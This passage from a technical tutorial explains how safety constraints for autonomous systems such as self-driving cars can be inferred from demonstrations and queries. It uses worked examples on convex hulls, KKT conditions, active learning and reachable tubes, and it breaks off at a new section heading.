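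A demonstration is now a driver's policy, observed over many trips. The learner turns a policy into a point by adding up each feature over a run, with discounting, and averaging the totals over many runs. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*. Suppose one feature equals 1 whenever the car is too close to the one in front, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A run in which this happens only at steps 0 and 3 has a total of 1 + 0.9³, or 1.73, and a run in which it always happens has a total of 10.

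Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the learner does not know. Each limit is then a linear inequality in the feature expectations.

### Mixtures of policies and single runs

The set of acceptable policies is convex because a driver can randomise between policies. If the driver tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two policies, each expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs. If both policies' expected costs are below a threshold, the mixture's is too.

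The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that some memoryless policy has the same expected costs as the mixture, so the coin toss is not essential. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the mixture does there, with later visits given less weight. The best policy in a CMDP may still need to randomise. According to the post, this is hard to justify to the public in applications such as autonomous driving. If a designer allows only deterministic policies, the acceptable set is generally no longer convex.

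Mixing policies also avoids the stalled lorry, because a driver who passes on the left on half of all trips and on the right on the others never hits it. But if sideways position is the only feature, driving straight into the lorry has the same average position as this mixture, so CoCoRL would permit it. The features therefore have to include collisions.

All of this concerns averages over many runs. A limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays under it (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10%. Its average cost of 10 meets a budget of 25, but each run in that 10% has a cost of four times the budget. They found a similar pattern when testing standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. On one task,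 policies from the CPO algorithm had an average cost of 19, while the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139.

Mixing policies can even raise the average cost of the worst runs. Suppose people accept a policy only if the worst tenth of its runs cost 25 or less on average. One policy costs 125 in 2% of runs and nothing otherwise, and another always costs 25. Both just meet this standard. If a driver tosses a coin before each run to choose between them, 1% of runs cost 125 and the rest of the worst tenth cost 25, for an average of 35. The convex hull of policies that meet this standard can therefore contain policies that fail it.

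An expected cost of exactly zero is an exception. The number of collisions cannot be negative, so a policy that averages zero collisions has no chance of one on any run. If this is true of every demonstrated policy, it is also true of every policy in their hull. It is difficult to confirm from data, because after 200 trips without a collision we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of trips have one.

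### Building the hull

Suppose the learner has five demonstrated policies, with these feature expectations:

| Policy | Following too closely | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.4 |

CoCoRL permits every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated policies' feature expectations. Each face of the hull becomes an inferred constraint. For a new task, the learner maximizes expected reward under these constraints, which means solving an ordinary constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

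With many features, the hull can have too many faces to handle. Two hundred points with ten features can have more than two billion. Lindner and colleagues therefore build a simpler hull by repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest from the current one. Starting from A, the farthest point is C, at a distance of 3. B is then the farthest from the line between A and C, at a distance of 2. The triangle ABC contains D, and E is only 0.11 outside it. If the designer accepts a tolerance of 0.15, the algorithm stops there with three constraints. Writing x for following too closely and y for speeding, they are

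x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Leaving E out makes the hull slightly smaller, so the learner forbids a little more than it has to but permits nothing new.

The first two constraints oddly require a car to follow too closely at least as much as the demonstrators did, because CoCoRL assumes convexity without free disposal. On an empty road, where x is always 0, no policy would satisfy them. A designer who knows that less of each feature is always safer can add free disposal, which replaces these two constraints with x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4, the highest values that anyone demonstrated. This fix is an inference from frontier estimation.

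### What the hull guarantees

Under the safety theorem, every policy in the hull meets the true limits if every demonstrated policy does. The demonstrators do not have to be good at their tasks, and the learner does not need to know their goals, the limits or even how many limits there are.

In practice, the learner estimates feature expectations from a finite number of runs. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough runs, the chosen policy is unlikely to exceed any threshold by more than a small margin, but the number needed can be large. For one cost between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, by Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 600 runs of a policy to be 95% sure that its true expected cost is no more than 0.5 above the measured average.

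Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For example, a policy at (2.5, 2.5) lies just outside the hull of all five demonstrated policies. The true limit could be 3x + 2y ≤ 11.4, which all five satisfy and this policy violates. The demonstrations are consistent with this limit, since drivers with no preference between safe policies could have chosen any of the five.

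*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result a "worst-case (pessimistic) constraint" because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. According to the survey, the method's main advantage is that the learner does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. A learner that does know them can sometimes work out which policies are forbidden, so it need not assume that all unseen behaviour is unsafe.

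When the environment hasn't changed, the hull adds little to the demonstrations. If the reward for a new task is a weighted sum of the same features, its highest value over the hull is always reached at a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy, so the learner could copy the best demonstrator for that task. The hull becomes useful when the environment changes, so that old policies have different feature expectations, or when the reward depends on something that is not among the features.

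### Random goals and chosen goals

If all the true limits are linear and there are finitely many states and actions, the acceptable set of feature expectations is a polytope. A demonstrator who maximises a weighted sum of the features ends up at one of its corners, apart from ties. Lindner and colleagues use this to work out how many demonstrators the learner needs when their goals are random and the next task comes from the same distribution. If the polytope has at most v corners, the chance that the hull lacks the best policy for the next task is at most δ after

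k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

demonstrations. With 20 corners and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,400. A collector who could choose the goals would need only 20, one for each corner.

This comparison is an inference, since the theorem covers only random goals, and it exaggerates the advantage of choosing. The proof starts from a sum that gives a much smaller number. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random goal leads to corner i. The hull lacks the best policy for the next task only if that task leads to a corner that none of the k earlier goals led to, which has probability

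p₁(1 − p₁)ᵏ + … + pᵥ(1 − pᵥ)ᵏ.

If all 20 corners are equally likely, this is 0.95ᵏ, which falls below 0.05 at k = 59. Even for the least favourable probabilities, fewer than 150 demonstrations are enough.

| How the goals arise | Demonstrations for 20 corners |
|---|---|
| Random, using the theorem's bound | 2,394 |
| Random, least favourable probabilities | under 150 |
| Random, all corners equally likely | 59 |
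| Chosen by the collector | 20 |

The theorem's bound is so high because the learner must be almost certain to see even a corner that only one goal in 400 leads to. After 59 random demonstrations, the chance of having missed such a corner is 86%. Missing it hardly matters if the next task is also random, because that task will seldom need the corner, but it matters a great deal if the designer wants the AI to drive an ambulance and few demonstrators were in a hurry. A 95% chance of seeing the corner takes about 1,200 random demonstrations, but a collector who knows which goal leads there needs only one. Choosing goals is therefore most useful for tasks that are rare among the demonstrators but important to the designer.

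The collector would also have to find those goals without knowing the polytope. They could start by asking drivers to favour different combinations of speed, comfort and distance from other cars.

### Demonstrators who are only roughly optimal

Real demonstrators do not always find the best policy. Lindner and colleagues prove a second convergence theorem for demonstrators who choose among safe policies at random, with better policies exponentially more likely. A parameter sets how strongly they favour better policies. If this parameter is 1 and there are two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and the same 20 corners, the bound is about 2.9 billion demonstrations.

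The proof also mistakenly treats the probability density at a corner as the probability of demonstrating that corner. If demonstrators choose from a continuous range of policies, the probability of demonstrating an exact corner is zero, so the hull can approach a corner but never include it. The theorem's conclusion that the learner eventually loses nothing therefore requires a finite set of possible policies.

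For most goals, the policies whose reward is within s of the best fill a small region at a corner, with volume proportional to s^d for d features. If the demonstrated policies have a positive density there, the loss shrinks like n^(-1/d) as the number of demonstrations n grows, the same rate as the error of the free disposal hull under uniform sampling. Skilled demonstrators with clear goals start with a much smaller loss because more of their policies fall close to the corner.

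### Why not learn a reward instead?

Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative, but it can fail even with perfect data if the designer relies on the inferred reward to penalise breaking the limits and has the AI maximise it without separate constraints.

Suppose a short cut past a school saves time, and residents accept a driver using it on at most 30% of trips. The best acceptable policy is to use it on exactly 30%. A reward function that ranks the short cut above the main road makes it best to use it every time, and one that ranks it below makes it best never to use it. Only a reward that ranks the two equally can explain a demonstration of the 30% policy, but then every policy is optimal, including using the short cut on every trip. Lindner and colleagues prove that there are CMDPs in which every reward that explains the demonstrations also makes some unacceptable policy optimal.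 *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the underlying mistake the "scalarization fallacy".

A new task can make the problem worse. If the time saved was worth 1 to the demonstrator, the learned penalty for the short cut is also 1. If the time is worth 2 to a new passenger, the benefit exceeds the penalty by 1, so the AI takes the short cut on every trip. A 30% limit on using the short cut would still hold.

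Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches when the learner already knows the demonstrator's reward. Learning a correction to that reward takes fewer samples than learning a separate cost function. The upper bounds on the samples needed differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ is 0.9, ignoring constants. In earlier experiments they cite, the correction performed at least as well in the environment where it was learned. But in a new environment, changes in the reward or in how the world responds to actions can cancel out the correction, as they do for the passenger in a hurry. Under the conditions of their theorem, the learned cost function keeps the new policy safe in the situations that the two environments share.

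Learning a reward may therefore be reasonable when an AI has one fixed task, but CoCoRL makes more sense when the same limits must hold across many tasks.

### Experiments in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL with 100 random seeds in 10-by-10 gridworlds, where an agent moves from cell to cell. They then tested it with about 200 demonstrations and 5 seeds in a driving simulator, where a car has to get through an intersection with other traffic. They compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning and with imitation learning, which copies the demonstrators' behaviour.

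CoCoRL learned safe policies, and its constraints also worked in new tasks and environments. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies. CoCoRL's constraints transfer because the theorem concerns only feature expectations. If the cost weights and thresholds stay the same, any policy whose feature expectations fall in the old hull is also safe in the new environment.

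The gridworld results are stronger evidence than the driving results. The driving tests used only five seeds, so a method that produced an unsafe policy one time in five would still have a 33% chance of producing none. A driving policy also counted as safe if it met the limits on average. One limit was that collisions occur in fewer than 5% of steps, which is too lenient for real roads.

The demonstrations were synthetic in both settings. The researchers used a computer to search for the best policy for each of a variety of goals, given the true limits. These policies go right up to a limit whenever that earns more reward, which is the most favourable case for a convex hull. Human drivers who keep a margin would produce a smaller hull, and the experiments do not show how much smaller.

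## Demonstrators who would have gone further: inferring what lies outside

CoCoRL works without information about the demonstrators' goals. A learner that has this information can also compare what the demonstrators did with what would have served their goals better. If a demonstrator passed up a better option, that option was probably forbidden.

Suppose someone drives at 0.5 with a gap of 0.25. On its own, this shows that the limit at that gap is at least 0.5. If the learner also knows that the driver was in a hurry and would have gone faster had people accepted it, the limit must be exactly 0.5. The limit is then a *binding constraint*, one that the demonstrator reached and would otherwise have crossed. By free disposal, speeds above 0.5 are also forbidden at shorter gaps. If the driver had been content with 0.3, the learner could not infer which speeds are forbidden.

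Knowing what is forbidden shows the collector how much acceptable behaviour the closure could still be missing, though it does not enlarge the closure, which depends only on acceptable examples. It can also determine the whole frontier when the designer knows the frontier's general form. If the limit is y = a√x for some unknown a, the hurried driver shows that a is 1, while the same demonstration without the goal shows only that a is at least 1.

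### A detour around something unseen

Suppose the coordinates are now positions on a map, and a driver crosses an open plain from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The learner knows that the driver wants the shortest route. The driver goes through (2, 1), which makes the trip 4.47 long instead of 4, so something must block the straight line.

Something must also block every other route shorter than 4.47. All of these cross the line x = 2 between (2, −1) and (2, 1), so a thin wall between those two points would explain the detour. A building with a corner at (2, 1) could explain it too, so the learner cannot tell how thick the obstacle is.

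The learner can still locate one point of the obstacle exactly. Cutting the corner slightly would have shortened the driver's trip and changed the route only near (2, 1), so the obstacle must reach that corner. The learner can't infer anything about what lies beside the straight parts of the route, because those parts can't be shortened.

### Marking cheaper routes as unsafe

In 2018, Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The learner knows how the vehicle moves, where each trip starts and ends, and the *cost* the demonstrator was minimising, such as distance or time. It divides the feature space into cells and must work out which are forbidden.

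It begins by using *hit-and-run sampling* to collect routes that the vehicle could have followed and that have a lower objective value than the demonstration. Starting from one such route, the learner repeatedly changes it in a random direction by a random distance, keeping the route feasible and its objective value below the demonstration's. Each route it finds must pass through at least one forbidden cell.

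The learner then gives every cell a 0 for allowed or a 1 for forbidden, so that

- the cells on each demonstrated route add up to 0, and
- the cells on each cheaper route add up to at least 1.

This is an integer program, and it usually has many solutions. To check whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the learner sets it to 0 and looks for a remaining solution. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden.

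Long routes that the demonstrator would have preferred, had they been allowed, tell us little about which cells are forbidden. If such a route passes through five cells of unknown status, it rules out only one of their 32 possible assignments, the one in which all five are allowed. Chou and colleagues therefore also change short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If moving a single point gives a route the demonstrator would have preferred, the new point must be forbidden.

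They illustrated the gain on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) forbidden regions are possible. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | Using safe routes only | Using cheaper routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the safe routes leave eight cells undecided, and the better routes that the demonstrators didn't take settle six of these. At least one of the last two must be forbidden, but no trip has a better route through just one of them, so further demonstrations cannot show whether one, the other or both are forbidden.

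With a single feature, one demonstration can be enough. In another test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground without entering any slope of 0.05 or more. From one such trip, the learner recovered the limit exactly, on a grid with steps of 0.005. The grid becomes a problem as features are added, since ten features with ten steps each give ten billion cells.

Chou and colleagues also recorded people steering a car around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. People rarely minimize the planning objective exactly, so a route with a slightly lower objective value may be perfectly acceptable. The learner therefore treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its value was more than 10% below the person's. The probability fell steadily from 1 at that threshold to 0 at the person's own value, so a route 5% below counted as unsafe with probability one half. The error in the learned region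 was the highest in any of their experiments.

### Only the rim of the forbidden region

This kind of learner can be certain only about the outer rim of the forbidden region, however many demonstrations it has. Chou and colleagues proved that if the vehicle moves at most Δx per step, every state the learner can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the region's boundary. To prove that one state on a route is forbidden, the learner must know that every other state on the route is safe, so the forbidden state is one step away from a safe one. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, the learner can establish at most the outer half metre of an obstacle. For continuous motion, the rim shrinks to the boundary itself.

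This matters less than it may seem, because a vehicle with the same step length cannot reach the interior without first landing in the rim. A more serious problem is that the learner often cannot establish the whole rim. When demonstrators minimise distance, no shorter path beside a long straight edge has just one state inside the obstacle, so the learner cannot prove that those parts of the rim are forbidden. A vehicle that cannot turn sharply also gives the learner fewer alternative routes to compare.

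Demonstrators' goals therefore affect what they can teach. Someone collecting demonstrations to learn about a particular part of the boundary needs a task in which crossing that part would earn the demonstrator a higher reward.

### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Instead of sampling cheaper routes, a learner can use calculus. At the best permitted choice, any small change that would lower the cost must run into a limit. The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* express this precisely. Suppose a demonstrator chooses a point z to minimise a cost c(z) under the limit g(z) ≤ 0. If z is the best choice among its neighbours then, apart from some irregular cases, there is a number λ, called a multiplier, such that

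1. g(z) ≤ 0, so the choice respects the limit;
2. λ ≥ 0;
3. λg(z) = 0, so λ can be positive only if the choice is exactly at the limit;
4. ∇c(z) + λ∇g(z) = 0, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase.

The fourth condition says that the pull of the cost and the push of the limit cancel out.

A driver might like speed but also want a short gap, because other cars cut into long ones. If this driver's cost is x − y, where x is the gap and y is the speed, lengthening the gap by 0.01 is worthwhile only if it allows more than 0.01 of extra speed. Under the true limit, the best choice is a gap of 0.25 and a speed of 0.5.

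The learner is given that choice and the cost, but not the limit. The cost gradient is (1, −1), which is not zero, so condition 4 requires λ to be positive. By condition 3, (0.25, 0.5) is therefore on the frontier. Condition 4 also shows that ∇g points in the direction (−1, 1), towards shorter gaps and higher speeds. The frontier is perpendicular to ∇g, so its slope is 1, which is correct. One demonstration has therefore given the learner a point on the frontier and the frontier's direction there.

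The direction is valuable if the acceptable set is convex, because the whole set then lies on one side of the tangent line. Suppose two drivers have costs x − 0.8y and x − 1.6y. They choose (0.16, 0.4) and (0.64, 0.8), where the slopes of the boundary are 1.25 and 0.625. At a gap of 0.28, the line joining the two points shows that the limit is at least 0.5, and the tangent at the first point shows that it is at most 0.55. In the earlier example of choosing the next demonstration, four confirmed edge demonstrations could only narrow the same limit to between 0.5 and 0.6. A driver who maximises a known weighted sum is in effect answering one of the questions that Kamenev studied.

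### Learning from people who are only locally right

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a constraint learner based on these conditions. The designer specifies the general form of the forbidden region, for example a union of boxes with unknown sides. The learner then searches for sides and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration at once. It can classify a given point as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided. If the form is right and the demonstrations satisfy the conditions exactly, the first two classifications are always correct, because the true region is among the solutions.

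The KKT conditions compare a demonstration only with small changes to it, which suits human demonstrators. Suppose the wall in the detour example runs from (2, −0.5) to (2, 1). The southern route is shorter, at 4.12, but the driver doesn't know the area and takes the northern one. A learner that assumes the driver took the shortest possible route would conclude that something blocks the south. A learner that uses the KKT conditions would conclude only that the driver could not have cut the northern corner.

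The learner can also infer less under the weaker assumption. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a line of zero thickness could explain the demonstrations, so the learner couldn't prove any area safe or unsafe. In another, explaining the demonstrations required two separate lines. Given that the obstacle was a single box, the learner could fill in everything between the lines and recover the obstacle exactly.

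The main test with people involved a robot bartender. In five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the robot's arm carried a drink without spilling it, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. The learner had to find 15 numbers describing these limits, and it recovered both the safe and the unsafe sets completely, even though the demonstrations were not optimal. An earlier method based on sampling more efficient routes failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. The result depends on the designer supplying the right shapes, so that the learner had to find only their sizes and positions.

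### Choosing tasks that lead to the uncertain edge

A collector who knows what demonstrators want can get edge demonstrations without asking for them, by setting tasks in which people's own goals take them to the edge. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automated this choice. Their algorithm, GP-ACL, represents the unknown limit with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point along with a measure of how uncertain it is. The algorithm repeats these steps:

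1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where existing demonstrations touch the limit, along with the limit's direction at each one, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several plausible limits from the fitted model.
3. On each plausible limit, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the cheapest path between them should press against the limit at that point.
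5. Ask for demonstrations of these trips and add them to the data.

Step 4 depends on which way the obstacle curves. If it bulges outwards at the uncertain point, the algorithm places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, just far enough apart to look safe, so the shortest path must bend tightly around it. If the obstacle curves inwards there, the algorithm searches along the line perpendicular to the boundary. The true shape is unknown, so the algorithm tries both methods.

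Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They then tested whether each method correctly classified thousands of random points as safe or unsafe.

| System | GP-ACL accuracy | Random requests | Errors per 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.9996 | 0.9788 | 4 against 212 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 1.0 | 0.9912 | 0 against 88 |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.9956 | 0.9492 | 44 against 508 |
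| Quadcopter | 0.9919 | 0.9423 | 81 against 577 |

For the unicycle, both methods correctly classified most of the space inside the obstacles, and the improvement came mainly near the obstacles' edges. The remaining errors can include classifying forbidden space as allowed, since a fitted Gaussian process lacks the closure's guarantee.

A solver computed the demonstrations, so the experiments do not show how people would respond to such requests, some of which they might refuse. For most of the starts and goals it chose, the algorithm required only a 0.55 probability of being safe under the fitted model, and for some starts only 0.3. Starting inside an obstacle is harmless when a solver computes the path, but anyone collecting demonstrations from real drivers would have to set a much higher threshold and accept less informative trips.

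### When the learner does not know how the world works

The KKT methods above need equations for how the vehicle moves, but *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* can work without them. Its learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraints. It then compares this policy with the demonstrators and treats whatever only the policy does as more likely to be forbidden. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves much like the demonstrators.

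Papadopoulos and Vouros note that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods usually look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations likely. They also warn that judging a whole run by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are safe can make the learner very conservative. For example, a run of 100 steps, each judged 99% safe, would score only 37%.

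Training by trial and error can also break the limits that the learner is trying to find. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, CF-KKT, avoids this by experimenting in a model of how actions change the state, which it learns from the demonstrations. It takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration and tries 64 randomly altered versions of it in the model. It keeps the versions that score better than the original and trains a neural network to treat them as unsafe. The network must also satisfy a simplified form of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

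The score of a stretch of H steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, γ is the discount factor and V is the highest total reward still available within the limits afterwards. Including V prevents the learner from choosing a short-term gain that leads to a dead end.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstration is the best one possible and the model and V are exact, any version with a higher score must break a limit during the stretch. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have done better by following that version and then continuing in the best permitted way.

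The assumptions never hold exactly, so the altered versions were checked against the true limits. Across five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the versions the algorithm kept did contain a violation. The rest were false alarms, which can lead the learner to forbid things that are allowed.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, a leading method that also trains on data that may contain violations. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the two regions were the same size, these scores would mean that CF-KKT found 83% of the forbidden region and ICSDICE found 60%. But every method marked the most suspicious 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the test shows how well each one ranked places by danger, not whether it would have drawn the limit in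 the right place.

On the five robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints broke the limit on 34.6% to 96.8% fewer steps than those trained with ICSDICE's. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 steps in a run of 1,000. But on two tasks the robot still broke the limit on more than 50 steps in 1,000, which would be unacceptable for most real limits.

The two parts of the method offset each other's errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on the altered versions, it rejected every step in a separate test set. When they used only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of five tasks. All these tests used computer-generated demonstrations.

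### Misjudged goals

When people pass up an action that would have served their goal better, all of these methods attribute the choice to a prohibition. If the learner has the goal wrong, it will infer prohibitions that do not exist.

Suppose the learner believes that the driver at (0.25, 0.5) cares twice as much about speed as they do, so that the driver minimizes x − 2y instead of x − y. It would infer a slope of 0.5 instead of 1. Extending that line to a gap of 0.64 gives an upper bound on speed of about 0.7, below the true limit of 0.8. The collector might then stop asking about speeds that people would have accepted.

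Allowing for uncertainty about the demonstrator's goal is safer, but the learner can then infer less. In Chou and colleagues' 2020 paper, how much less depended on which behaviour the possible goals could explain. With 20 unknown weights, all positive, the learner still recovered an obstacle exactly, because every possible goal favoured short paths. With only two unknown weights that could also be negative, it learned nothing, since the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path, which would explain a detour without any obstacle.

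Zhang and colleagues also tested a learner that has to estimate the reward too. Violations rose on all five robot tasks, to about two to six times their earlier level. Training the estimated reward to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values reduced violations, but a designer who knew those slopes would have little need to estimate the reward.

### Habit and caution

People also pass up good options out of habit. Yang and Sibai analyse one such case in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). Their learner assumes that the expert follows a known controller and departs from it only for safety. If the expert also departs from it for other reasons, the learner marks safe but unvisited states as forbidden. For example, drivers who always pass a parked van on the left could teach an AI that passing on the right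 is forbidden. More demonstrations from people with the same habit would not correct this error.

Caution has a similar effect. If a hurried driver keeps a margin and goes no faster than 0.4 when the limit is 0.5, a learner that uses the KKT conditions will place the limit at 0.4 and mark higher speeds as forbidden. A learner that doesn't know the driver's goal would also permit speeds only up to 0.4, but it would leave higher speeds undecided.

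A designer can allow for imperfect demonstrators by counting only much better alternatives as evidence, but this can discard most of the information. In the detour example, suppose the driver's route may be up to 10% longer than necessary. Then only routes shorter than 4.07 are certainly blocked. These cross the halfway line within 0.36 of the straight route, so the learner can infer a wall with a half-length of only 0.36 there, instead of 1. With an allowance of 12%, even the straight route might have been open, so the learner can infer nothing.

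An easy precaution is to let accepted behaviour override inferred prohibitions. When a new demonstration passes through a cell that the learner had inferred to be forbidden, Chou and colleagues' 2018 method drops the more efficient route that had led to that inference. This helps only if somebody eventually demonstrates the behaviour, or the collector asks people about it directly.

### Limits that depend on the vehicle

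Even with perfect demonstrations and known goals, the learned region may not be the one the designer had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues distinguish the *failure set*, where something has already gone wrong, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which failure has become unavoidable. For example, the failure set includes a car touching a tree, and the tube also includes a car one metre from the tree at high speed.

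A driver who avoids only crashes and a driver who avoids every state that must lead to a crash behave identically, so demonstrations cannot distinguish between the two regions. Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal learner recovers the tube. Their learner compares how often an unconstrained policy visits each state s with how often the demonstrators do, and assigns the state a cost of

log(visits by the unconstrained policy / visits by the demonstrators).

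If the unconstrained policy visits every state at least occasionally and the demonstrators visit every state outside the tube, this cost is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. The second condition is hard to meet, and any safe state the demonstrators never visit also gets an infinite cost, even if they avoid it only out of habit.

They tested the result on a simulated car-like robot avoiding a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations from trained software for each of two versions of the robot. The learned regions resembled the tubes they computed directly, and the region was larger for the less agile version.

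The tube is more useful to learn for an AI that will drive the same vehicle, but it causes problems when the vehicle changes. The limit in the gap-and-speed example, y ≤ √x, depends on how quickly the car can stop. At a gap of 0.25, the original car's limit is 0.5. With brakes half as strong, the limit would be √(x/2), which is 0.35 at the same gap. With brakes twice as strong, it would be 0.71. A limit learned from the original car would therefore make the car with stronger brakes needlessly slow.

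Transferring a limit the other way, from a very agile vehicle to a clumsier one, is more dangerous. Qadri and colleagues show that it can work well if the clumsier vehicle plans far enough ahead never to enter the learned region. If the AI only checks whether the car's current state is inside the region, it would let the car with weak brakes travel at 0.5 with a gap of 0.25, too fast to stop in time.

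They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently, learning a forbidden region from each, and keeping only the part that all the regions share. That part should come close to the failure set itself. For each new vehicle, the designer would then have to calculate the states from which it could no longer avoid that set. Without this calculation, the shared region would fail to rule out speeds that only the car with the best brakes could handle.

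## Asking people about both sides of the edge

All the learners described so far work from behaviour that people accepted. A collector can also show people behaviour and ask them to accept or reject it.

A "no" limits how much acceptable behaviour the estimate could be missing. If people accept a speed of 0.45 at a gap of 0.25 but reject 0.55, the limit at that gap lies between the two, so a learner that permits only 0.45 is at most 0.1 too strict there. Free disposal extends the rejection to higher speeds and shorter gaps. Convexity can extend it to longer gaps too. Suppose people also accept a speed of 0.2 at a gap of 0.04. If they accepted a speed of 0.8 at a gap of 0.4 as well, they would have to accept every mixture of those two pairs, including the speed of 0.55 at a gap of 0.25 that they rejected, so a speed of 0.8 at a gap of 0.4 must be forbidden.

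The collector can also choose each question in light of earlier answers. Suppose the gap is 0.36, where the true limit is 0.6, and the learner knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1. The collector always asks about the middle of the remaining interval:

| Question | Speed | Answer | The limit is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | 0.5 and 0.625 |
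| 4 | 0.563 | yes | 0.563 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.594 | yes | 0.594 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.609 | no | 0.594 and 0.609 |
| 7 | 0.602 | no | 0.594 and 0.602 |

This method, called *bisection*, locates the limit to within 0.01 after seven answers and to within 0.001 after ten. With random accepted speeds at the same gap, the collector would need about 60 demonstrations for an average shortfall of 0.01 and about 600 for 0.001.

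A learner that sets the limit at the middle of the final interval needs one fewer question for the same accuracy, but it may permit a speed that people would reject. A cautious learner should use the lower end, which people have accepted.

### From one gap to the whole frontier

Rejections help much less if the collector asks about random behaviour. With n random speeds at one gap, the fastest accepted speed and the slowest rejected one are both typically about 1/n from the limit. The learner gains an upper bound, but its estimate improves no faster than before.

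Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2007), derived the best rates that any method can guarantee with random questions (passive learning) and with adaptive ones (active learning). They measure error by the volume that the learner misclassifies. For reliable answers and d features, their rates are as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Frontier | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
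|---|---|---|
| Limited steepness | n^(-1/d) | n^(-1/(d-1)) |
| Twice smooth | n^(-2/(d+1)) | n^(-2/(d-1)) |

Random questions give the same rates that the free disposal hull (FDH) and data envelopment analysis (DEA) achieve with uniform accepted demonstrations. Adaptive questions give rates with the same exponents as demonstrations placed on the frontier.

The exponents match because each bisection search locates a point on the frontier, as one edge demonstration would, and the number of questions it needs grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. Castro and Nowak's procedure, which follows Korostelev's earlier work on sequential designs, draws evenly spaced parallel lines through the feature space and searches along each one for the point where it crosses the frontier. It then estimates the frontier by fitting a separate polynomial through each group of neighbouring crossings. Locating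 a crossing to within e takes about log₂(1/e) questions, which is 7 for an error of 0.01 and 20 for one in a million.

In the driving example, a collector who knows the two ends of the curve can pick 14 evenly spaced speeds and search for the shortest acceptable gap at each. Asking 12 questions per speed, or 168 in all, guarantees a missing area below 0.001 while permitting only mixtures of accepted behaviour. The same accuracy takes about 21,000 uniform demonstrations, or 12 placed exactly on the limit.

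Neighbouring answers can reduce the number of questions. If the collector knows that a speed of 0.5 needs a gap of 0.25 and a speed of 0.6 needs 0.36, the gap for 0.55 must lie between them, which saves about three questions. According to Castro and Nowak, a more careful scheme removes the logarithmic factor when the frontier's steepness is limited and answers are reliable.

A fixed grid of questions, such as one that varies speed and gap in steps of a tenth, is a poor substitute. *Multivariate change estimation for a stochastic heat equation from local measurements* (2024) notes that regular grids cannot match even the rate achieved by random points when the frontier is smooth. If a level stretch of the frontier runs between two rows of the grid, shifting it between those rows changes none of the answers.

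### When people disagree near the limit

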